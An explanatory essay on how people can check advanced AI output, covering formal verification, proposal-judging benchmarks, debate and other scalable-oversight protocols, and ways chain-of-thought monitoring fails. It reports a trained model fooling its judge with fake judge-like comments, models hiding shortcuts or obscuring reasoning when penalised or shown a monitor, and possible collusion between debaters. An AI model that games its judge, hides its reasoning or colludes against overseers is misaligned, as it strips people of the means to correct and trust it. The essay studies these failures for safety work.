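A proof can show that something never happens, so it can settle some claims that nothing is wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) recounts that Andrew Wiles's 129-page proof took months to verify. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, took 11 days to write a version that a computer can check, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician does not have to read those lines, because the proof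 checker Lean checks them. She still needs to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement at the end, with its definitions, matches Fermat's theorem.

For software, it is harder to decide what statement to prove. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that uses fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on many generated inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash, but an untested input could still cause a crash. Claude's proofs cover every input up to a certain size, and during the work Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

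The proofs described in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) cover inputs smaller than 64 MB at 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests feed data into the libraries. They show that the program will exit normally, without a crash or a memory error, on a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. A library that decodes images could meet this standard and still get every colour wrong. The proofs also do not cover code that the tests never reach, or a real computer that behaves differently from the model.

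All machine-checked proofs have these limits. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, written for a verification company, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the technique but notes that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, discusses TLA+, a language for describing and checking software designs, and points out that somebody has to think of a property before anyone can verify it. One of his examples is a rule that at most one traffic light is ever green, which a junction would satisfy even if all its lights stayed red for ever.

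The city could ask for a proof that the barrier's gates are never open while the tide gauge reads more than two metres. Software that never opened the gates would meet this requirement, though no ship could enter the port. The proof would also still be valid if the gauge stuck at 1.8 metres and the gates stood open during a storm.

Wentworth doubts that formal verification would help him check code he had outsourced, because specifying exactly what he wants would take at least as much work as writing the code. An AI system could draft the specification, and it might be short enough to read. A proof would then show that the code has every property in the specification, but he would still have to decide whether the specification left anything out.

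### Research that people score, test or argue about

Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them. What he calls "number go up" research has a clear measure of success, such as how well a model predicts internet text. In normal science, researchers also ask vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future, people have little to rely on except thinking and arguing.

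Carlsmith considers the record of normal science fairly strong, because experiments and mathematics help researchers agree. Conceptual research has a weaker record, and its disagreements last much longer. Some work on AI safety is conceptual, including overall strategies and arguments about dangers that nobody can test yet. He would first automate the field's experimental work, whose results people can evaluate, and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

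His categories depend on how people can evaluate a piece of work, not on the kind of thinking behind it. Einstein's theory of relativity required a great conceptual advance, but it isn't conceptual research by this definition, because people could test it with mathematics and experiments.

Wentworth objected that normal science depends on conceptual insight more than this suggests. He had looked up how long brain cells take to reabsorb certain chemical messengers and found estimates of about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would only produce both numbers again. He thinks one group was not measuring what it thought it was, and somebody has to have that idea before anyone can test it. Carlsmith replied that if an AI system proposed the explanation, researchers could probably test it. Both can be right, because experiments can confirm a proposed explanation without showing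 that nobody has overlooked a better one.

The flood question has parts in each category. The city can score a storm model by how closely it reproduces past floods. It can plant some marshland to test whether it weakens waves. But it has to settle by argument how much it owes residents who will be living there in fifty years.

### Judging research before anyone does it

A research proposal is a form of advice, since it recommends work for somebody else to do. Anyone judging it before the work begins has to decide without results, as the city must with its barrier. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests how well language models judge AI safety research proposals. A model sees two proposals and has to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred.

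An AI model wrote the proposals in answer to research questions. To produce the labels, four researchers individually scored three proposals for each question on a scale from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only scores that researchers gave with strong confidence after the discussion, and only pairs of proposals whose overall scores differed by at least two points. After they also limited how often any one proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained.

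People's likely accuracy on the same test was estimated by taking a researcher's score for each proposal from the other discussion pair and checking whether the proposal with the winning label scored higher. It did 77% of the time. A more usual method, which compares only pairs for which another researcher had scored both proposals, gave 83% but could cover only 50 of the 92 pairs.

The best model, Fable 5, chose the winning proposal 60% of the time. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Almost all the other models, including some of the best at carrying out long tasks, scored within the range that guessing would produce. Fable 5 scored 69% on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. Partly for this reason, Baig and colleagues think future models could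 close the gap with human researchers.

A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable 5 had used very little reasoning and had no access to web search. People and models may therefore both have performed below their full ability. The labels record what researchers preferred, since nobody carried out the proposals to find out which were better. The 77% applies only to pairs on which some researchers were confident and saw a large difference. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions and the filtering, so one expert's preference on an ordinary pair of proposals is little help in predicting another's.

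Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, asked a narrower question, whether the proposed experiments could properly test the hypothesis. They started with papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers had largely agreed about soundness. A language model then extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper, leaving out the results. This produced 1,099 proposals, 458 with low soundness scores and 641 with high ones. Twelve language models had to identify which proposals belonged to each group.

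With a standard instruction, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals on average. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject a proposal unless it was clearly strong, false approvals fell to 19.9%, but the models also rejected most of the sound proposals.

| Instruction | Unsound proposals flagged (recall) | Sound proposals flagged (false alarm rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 8.2% |
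| Strict | 80.1% | 63.8% |

The strict instruction made the models flag far more proposals without making them better at telling sound ones from unsound ones. They flagged unsound proposals more often than sound ones by 18 percentage points with the standard instruction and by 16 points with the strict one. GPT-5.4 was the most extreme case: it did best with the standard instruction but rejected every proposal with the strict one.

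The conference reviewers had seen complete papers, so their scores may have depended on results that the models could not see. To test this, 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. Even a system that searches the scientific literature approved nearly all proposals at its lower thresholds and about two-thirds of the unsound ones at a stricter threshold.

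When Ho and colleagues introduced a severe flaw into 100 sound proposals, altering them so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. The study covers only machine learning and does not show how well people would do. Its 12 models are older than some of those in TASTE, but the newer models in TASTE, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, still scored near chance.

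Both studies are evidence against the idea that checking is always easier than producing. Language models can now write detailed research proposals, and one model wrote every proposal in TASTE, but models are still poor at predicting which proposals experts will prefer. Checking might be easier if the models could run a small experiment first, because they would then have results to check.

### Which parts of the flood question can the city check?

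The adviser's recommendation combines many claims, and some are much easier to check than others. The table lists six, starting with the easiest.

| Claim | How the city can check it | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cost figures add up to the stated total | Repeat the sums | Whether the prices are right |
| The gates never open while the gauge reads above two metres | Run a proof checker | Whether the gauge works and the rule is the right one |
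| The storm model fits past floods | Score it against the tide records | Storms unlike any on record |
| Marshland weakens the waves by a third | Plant a trial stretch and measure the waves | Whether the result holds along the whole shore and in a great storm |
| The answer omits nothing important | Confirm each omission that a reviewer reports | Omissions that nobody has reported |
| The barrier is the best choice for the next fifty years | Argue about it | Most of the question |

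A mistake in any of these claims could change the decision, so strong checks on the early ones do not make up for weak checks on the later ones. Suppose all the figures are right and the barrier would save the city $40 million more than the marsh over fifty years, after costs. The barrier would also destroy a beach that the marsh would preserve. If the beach is worth more than $40 million to the residents, the city should choose the marsh, but it cannot use a gauge, proof or trial to find out what the beach is worth.

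## Helping a weaker judge through decomposition, critique and debate

The city's engineers cannot judge the adviser's whole recommendation, but they can check a price, a drawing or a tide record. Scalable oversight is a group of methods that use such checks, usually with help from other AI systems, to help a weaker overseer judge a stronger system's work. Researchers designed most of these methods for training, where the overseer's verdicts become the rewards that shape what a system learns to do. An overseer can also use them to judge a single answer.

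### Splitting a judgement into parts

People can break up a question that is too hard to judge as a whole. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes factored cognition, in which a person divides a difficult task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. The city could decide whether the barrier is worth its cost by asking separately how much it would cost to build and run, and how much damage it would prevent. It could then divide these questions further until an engineer could answer each part in an hour.

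Iterated amplification turns decomposition into a training method. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, developers build a training signal for a hard question by combining answers to easier subquestions. A system that learns to give the combined answer directly can then help people answer the parts of an even harder question.

Recursive reward modelling applies the same idea to grading. A reward model learns from people's ratings to predict how they would rate new work. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, describe both methods as ways to break a hard evaluation into simpler ones that people can supervise and recombine. For the flood adviser, recursive reward modelling could work like this:

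1. Engineers rate attempts at a job they can judge unaided, such as finding the supplier's quotation behind a price. Developers train a reward model on these ratings, and then train an assistant that earns high scores from it.
2. The engineers use this assistant to rate whole cost estimates. Their ratings produce a second reward model and a second assistant, which is good at estimates.
3. The engineers use both assistants to rate complete recommendations, and the developers train the adviser on the result.

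Every stage depends on the ones before it. If the first assistant has learned to accept out-of-date quotations, the engineers will reward estimates that contain them, and the adviser will learn to write such estimates.

Small errors also add up when the sub-answers are combined. If a conclusion depends on eight sub-answers all being right, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all eight are right only 66% of the time. And splitting a question doesn't reveal a part that nobody thought to include, such as the river behind the barrier.

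### Rewarding steps or results

Developers who have divided a task into steps can reward the steps or the final result. Ought, the organisation behind the research assistant Elicit, calls a system process-based if people understand its steps and supervise each one, and outcome-based if developers train the whole system on its final results. In one of its examples, an outcome-based adviser on business decisions learns from the returns its decisions bring, while a process-based one learns to recommend decisions that a human supervisor, using AI tools to examine the options, judges to be good before the results are known. In Carlsmith's terms, supervising steps is still output-focused, because each step is a small output that the supervisor judges.

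Ought gives two reasons to prefer supervising a system's steps over its outcomes. For many important questions, the outcome comes too late to learn from, as with a barrier built to last fifty years. Training on outcomes also rewards a system for gaming the measure of success, and a more capable system will find more ways to do that. People already trust some things because of their design alone. Engineers who had never watched an earlier copy of the James Webb Space Telescope unfold in space still expected it to work, because its deployment followed a plan they understood.

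Rewarding steps can also improve results, and Overman and Bayati cite research in which it worked better in mathematics than rewarding only the outcome. But developers who start with understandable parts can nearly always raise the overall score by adjusting all the parts together, and the parts then lose their separate meanings. According to Ought, this happened in computer vision and language processing.

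Ought hoped a process-based system could resist this pressure by having one component reject any change that blurred another component's role. A reader of its post doubted that the people maintaining the system would keep such a component when they could get better results without it. The reader thought separate parts were more likely to survive because they are cheap to reuse. For example, a robot maker can buy a general vision system instead of training its own.

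### Asking another system for flaws

For answers that are hard to break into parts, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests training systems to point out flaws that people can then confirm. A critic may be mistaken. For example, it may report that the cost estimate omits dredging when the port authority has already agreed to pay for that. The engineer may therefore need a second critic to check the first one's work.

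*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes early experiments, from 2022 and 2024, in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes reported problems that did not exist. Larger models were better critics, but their own work was harder to criticise. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) mentions later large-scale training for mathematics in which one model critiques a proof and another critiques the critique.

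### A debate about the barrier's cost

Debate continues this exchange until the judge can settle the remaining disagreement. In the version Irving and colleagues proposed, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and then a human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, but neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer.

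Suppose Alice, the flood adviser, says the barrier will cost $800 million, and Bob, a second system of equal ability, says this is too low. The estimate runs to thousands of lines, so the city's engineer does not read it. Instead, Alice must divide her figure into parts that add up to it, and Bob must choose the part he disputes.

| Alice's claim | Bob's reply |
|---|---|
| $800 million is $520 million for foundations and piers plus $280 million for gates and machinery | The gates and machinery cost more |
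| $280 million is $160 million for the gates plus $120 million for the machinery | The gates cost more |
| $160 million is $80 million for steel plus $80 million for making and fitting the gates | The steel costs more |
| $80 million is 8 gates, each with 2,000 tonnes of steel at $5,000 a tonne | The design has 10 gates |

The engineer opens the official drawing and counts ten gates. Alice has left out $20 million of steel, so she loses. The engineer has checked three sums, a multiplication and a drawing. A longer estimate adds little work, because if each statement halves the disputed part, twenty statements are enough to narrow a million lines to one.

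The debate is short because it follows only one line of argument. Once Bob has found the missing gates, Alice cannot defend her figure by saying she was generous about the foundations. Irving and colleagues would have the judge treat such a change of subject as a defeat, though it would be reasonable in ordinary conversation. The verdict shows only that $800 million is wrong, and any other figure Bob proposed could be wrong too. It also depends on a drawing that neither system could have altered.

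Training with debate removes the need to run a debate for every question. If Alice has learned that Bob will find her errors, she should give an honest figure at the start.

### What debate can do in theory

Irving and colleagues' central hope is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They support it with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. In the analogy, they replace the human judge with a fast program, H, that outputs yes or no.

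| Procedure | The answer to question q is yes if | Problems the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The judge decides alone | H(q) says yes | Those a computer can solve quickly (P) |
| One adviser offers evidence x | Some x makes H(q, x) say yes | Those with a "yes" that is quick to check (NP) |
| Alice offers x and Bob replies with y | Some x makes H(q, x, y) say yes for every y | A larger class (Σ₂P) |
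| Alice and Bob take many turns | Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob could say | Those a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory (PSPACE) |

The board game Go shows why more turns help. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's first move is good. But if two champions play the game to its end, the novice can count the score.

Interactive proofs can solve the same class of problems as debate with a single prover, but they cannot cover every task that depends on human judgement. Debate needs the judge to decide only a small claim at the end.

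The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes, and that the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues therefore call it an analogy. They worry that people may keep believing what they want to hear, as the mayor might about her barrier. They also want debaters to be able to argue that a question has no known answer, which might be the honest reply about the next fifty years of storms. The judge has to set the standard for accepting that argument carefully, because debate would be useless if "nobody can know" always won.

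### Flaws that neither side can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, so a debater may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. Suppose Alice claims that 8,633 is prime. She splits the smaller numbers into ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that 89 is a factor, so he keeps choosing the range that contains it until only 89 is left, and the judge divides 8,633 by 89.

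Now suppose the number is the product of two primes with 300 digits each. A fast test proves that it is not prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them. Alice makes the same argument. Both debaters know that one of her ranges contains a factor, but Bob cannot tell which to choose, so he will probably lose. An argument like Alice's is called an obfuscated argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits the discovery of the problem to 2020 work by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, in which debaters on the wrong side built long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not rebut simply.

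The same problem could arise with the flood barrier. A tank test might show that its gates shake in waves, while Alice claims that they are safe at each of 10,000 wave frequencies. If each frequency takes a month to simulate, Bob knows that at least one of her claims is wrong but has no practical way to find out which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes two responses. One is doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice has to write out her complete argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob can then go through every step and point to a bad one, which takes only a reasonable amount of computing. But Alice has to include even the parts nobody disputes. For software, that would mean documentation so complete that it already answered every plausible criticism.

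Prover-estimator debate keeps the arguments short by giving Bob a different job:

1. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into sub-claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each sub-claim is to be true.
3. Alice chooses a sub-claim for which she thinks his probability is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen sub-claim until it is small enough for a person to judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's probabilities are, provided she has named the right direction.

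Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of 100 ranges contains a factor and neither debater knows which, he can give each range a 1% chance of containing it. Whichever range Alice chooses, it probably contains no factor, and Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point. If she obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about a hundredth of a point, so she gains almost nothing.

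Bob can use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion depends on 100 sub-claims, all of them true. Bob can claim that exactly one is false but that he doesn't know which. He then gives each sub-claim a 99% probability of being true, which is off by only one percentage point, but his claim implies that her conclusion is certainly false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε. A small ρ means that the conclusion can still hold when some sub-answers are wrong.

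| How the conclusion depends on the sub-claims | ρ |
|---|---|
| It needs a majority of 99 studies, and 66 support it | About 4 |
| It needs a majority of 99 studies, and 50 support it | 50 |
| It needs all 100 sub-claims | 100 |

In the first row, 17 of the 66 supporting studies must be wrong to overturn the majority. If those 17 are chosen at random, each study has a 17/66 (26%) chance of being wrong, and the conclusion changes every time. ρ is therefore 66/17, or about 3.9.

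An honest prover wins against any estimator if she has a stable argument whose sub-claims she can answer. An honest estimator with computing power comparable to a dishonest prover's can win against her on average, even if the argument is unstable. If the only arguments for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects the claim, so it tends to err on the side of caution. The proof is also new, and a July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

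Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol in October 2026. Alice divides her claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses, or choose a sub-claim at random for further debate. In the first row of the table, if the majority does not in fact support Alice, at least 17 of her 66 studies must be bad, so Bob can find one at least a quarter of the time by choosing at random, without knowing where the flaw is. The argument about ranges of factors fails if even one range contains a factor, so Bob can reject it as too sensitive.

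The chance of catching Alice falls with each level of division. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, one debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim, and 293 debates have a 99% chance. If each division produces 99 sub-claims, checking every sub-claim at the lowest level would take 970,299 judgements.

Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee covers every question. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and the guarantee holds only on average over many questions. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgement only by collecting verdicts. Further progress would require knowing something about how people reach those verdicts.

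Stability affects what the city should ask. Alice's claim that the barrier costs exactly $800 million fails if a single line of the estimate is wrong, whereas a claim that it costs less than $900 million would still be true if the estimate had left out two gates.

### Do debates help people and weaker models?

These theorems do not show how well actual people or language models judge a debate. Early experiments had mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. In 2023 and 2024, debate helped when the debaters could read a text the judge could not see, but the benefit was much less consistent when the judge had the same information.

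Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules). Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange about them, and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 defended one statement each, with three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject.

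Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. Carro and colleagues used consultancy as a baseline, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. A debate that only unsettled people's beliefs would have moved accuracy towards 50%, the rate expected from guessing, so 57.6% is a modest result.

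Other participants read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. The increase was not statistically significant, and the 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%, which includes chance. An increase would be expected if participants had applied what they learned from the debate to the new question.

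Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined participants' votes in groups, weighting each vote by the person's confidence. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing to what people had gained from reading it.

The AI judges, all less capable than the debaters on standard benchmarks, gave a much less consistent picture. These are their results when the researchers did not instruct them to hold any particular belief beforehand:

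| Judge | Before the debate | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes, for the worse |

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported better results for weak AI judges. In their version, one model, the proposer, solves a programming problem or a puzzle about coloured grids and defends its solution. A critic, which is a copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees and argues its case. A weaker judge sees the problem and the whole exchange and decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right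 and wrong solutions, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the work itself: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| Grid puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler prompt | 99% → 98% |
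| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The last column covers a sample of the judges' correct verdicts. Where debate helped, the judge treated the critic's statement as something to check, and so accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge often just summarised the critic's statement. The critic in those pairings was also no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judge had little to gain by listening to it. Five pairings are too few to separate these two explanations. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference.

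These two studies gave their judges different tasks. A model can test a program by tracing what it does with a given input, but it cannot work out the history of supersonic airliners from two short, contradictory speeches, and Carro and colleagues gave their judges no documents to consult. One of their debaters also had to defend a false statement, while the critic in the earlier study was free to agree. Most of their AI judges started with accuracies above 84%, so a debate could easily do more harm than good. One study measured change from the judge's first answer, while the other measured improvement over consultancy.

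The city would face both situations. The engineer can settle a debate about the cost of steel by checking a drawing, but has nothing similar to check in a debate about how residents will value their beach in 2076, and so must choose between two persuasive speakers.

### Training with debate

Training a system through debate demands more of the judge than giving a single verdict does, because the system can learn what the judge gets wrong. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. The judge did not see the correct answers, which the researchers used only for measurement.

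When the model trained alone, it soon learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that looked like the judge's own. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which earned whatever share of the judge's votes the solver lost. Accuracy then peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% in a run that rewarded correct answers directly, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two peaks.

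In early trials without a length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques, which the judge tended to prefer. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but such a limit could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. They think critics will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

A second round of argument helped more here than in the study by Elasky and colleagues, but only when the judge was very weak. The normal judge gained nothing from it. When the researchers turned off the judge's reasoning and restricted it to fewer than fifty words, letting the solver answer the critic raised accuracy nearly to the level that debate had achieved with the normal judge.

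Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver to set out its work in numbered steps, without any critic. This did worse than the ordinary single-model training, which suggests that a tidy layout alone does little to help a judge. The experiment did not test process supervision, because the judge still rewarded only the final answer.

### Letting the advisers settle their disagreement

A debater gains nothing by conceding, even when its opponent is right. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead give two AI consultants, who start with different answers, the shared goal of finding the right one. In each turn, each consultant reads the other's arguments, looks for the crux (the premise or step on which the disagreement depends), and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. The exchange stops when they agree or run out of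 turns, and a weaker judge then gives the final answer.

On three sets of expert-level questions, judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The method can help even a judge who is only guessing. Suppose the consultants agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on a wrong answer in 20%, and fail to agree in the other 30%. A judge who accepts every agreement and otherwise tosses a coin will be right 65% of the time. In a debate the two sides never agree, so the same judge would be right only 50% of the time.

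The extra accuracy in this example comes entirely from the consultants. Jiang and colleagues assume that the consultants reason honestly, and acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat either method. If two copies of the flood adviser both wanted to run the barrier's software, they could quickly agree to recommend this, and the judge would have no objections to consider. An overseer who relies on their agreement therefore needs evidence about the advisers, which has to come from monitoring.

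### Oversight across a larger gap in ability

A judge who can oversee a slightly stronger adviser may fail with a much stronger one. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how success changes with the gap in strength. They had language models play four games, each with a guard that tries to maintain oversight and an opponent that tries to defeat it. In one game the guard looks for a hidden fault in computer code, and in another it judges a debate.

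They rated the players with Elo scores, a system from chess. If the guard's rating in a game is G and the opponent's is H, the guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A guard 400 points behind in the game itself therefore wins one time in eleven. The researchers then fitted lines relating each model's rating in a game to its general ability, as measured by ratings from a public website where people compare chatbots. The slopes varied from game to game. Stronger models were much better at planting faults in code but only slightly better at finding them. In debate, stronger models were better judges but not more successful debaters, which favours the overseer.

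Engels and colleagues used these lines to study nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. More steps make each gap smaller, but every step has to succeed. Two steps that each work 80% of the time give 64% overall. They calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps when the strongest system was 400 points of general ability above the first guard:

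| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, where players try to identify a hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden faults in code | 10.0% |
| A simulated attempt by an AI system to escape | 9.4% |

The chances fall further for stronger systems. Debate has the best result, but its judge only chooses between two sides, so guessing would be right half the time. The setup also assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge. These numbers come from simple games between models from early 2025, so they are better evidence of how steeply oversight can decline than of how well it would work today.

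### Use by leading developers

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found no documented case, as of October 2026, of a leading AI developer relying on these protocols in production. The debate training at Google DeepMind was a research experiment, and the layered critiques of mathematical proofs are a narrower method related to debate.

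Developers do use simpler kinds of AI criticism. Bodkin and colleagues cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. Cherny places Anthropic at a stage where automatic reviews help guard AI-written code and people step in only for exceptions, so in most cases no human judge reads what the AI critics find.

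## How monitoring fails when systems are capable or adversarial

When a debate about the barrier gives the engineers nothing to check, or two copies of the adviser agree too readily, the city has to rely on evidence about the adviser itself, most of which comes from its chain of thought. During 2026, developers and outside researchers reported several ways the chain of thought can become less informative, some of which can occur without any bad intent by the model.

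### Penalising what the reasoning admits

If a monitor catches a model planning a shortcut in its chain of thought, developers can penalise such plans in training, but the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. Suppose an honest attempt scores 0.4 points on average, a shortcut scores 1, and mentioning the shortcut brings a penalty of 0.8. An openly planned shortcut then scores only 0.2, which is less than an honest attempt, but a shortcut the model doesn't mention still scores 1.

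Google accidentally applied a penalty of this kind in a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses the run, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

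If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those features, 1,000 shortcuts at the start, 112 of them silent, would have become 1,260 at the end, 459 of them silent. A monitor that only counted mentions would have reported a large improvement. The penalty is the likely cause of the drop in mentions, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading. The runs were small, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

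Google cites the accident as a reason for its policy of not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). The policy removes direct pressure on the model to obscure its reasoning, but indirect pressure remains. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which rewarding only the final output taught models to obscure their reasoning, which they then also did on new tasks. In another case, a model's reasoning became harder to read after training on documents that described a monitor and the threat of shutdown, although none of them contained an example of obscured reasoning. Rewarding short reasoning to save money also removes steps that a monitor needs.

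### Reasoning that the model does not write down

A language model produces one token at a time, with one pass through its layers for each token. A single pass allows only a limited number of sequential steps, so in a long calculation the model has to write out intermediate results for later passes to read. A stronger model can do more in each pass. To multiply 47 by 36, a weak model may have to write 1,410 and 282 before it can add them, while a stronger one writes 1,692 at once, so its monitor sees the result without the steps.

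UK AISI measured how well GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solves competition mathematics problems without writing out any reasoning. It estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimate may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. Still, if a model can solve, without writing, problems that take people about half an hour, it can probably also take account of a mayor's preference without writing.

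Some designs would deliberately move more of the reasoning out of the text. In one called recurrent depth, Tech Brew explains, a model loops its internal state back through itself instead of writing out every intermediate step. The Information reported that Astra uses it. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, warned that the shift could be the worst development for AI safety so far.

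Monitoring gets harder the more reasoning a model can do between one readable word and the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a measure of this, opaque serial depth, which Redwood Research has turned into a specific procedure. It is roughly the longest sequence of steps a model can take without passing through text. Suppose a network has 100 layers and each counts as one step. If it runs the middle 60 layers four times before producing a token, its depth rises from 100 to 280, but it still has to write something before it can go much further.

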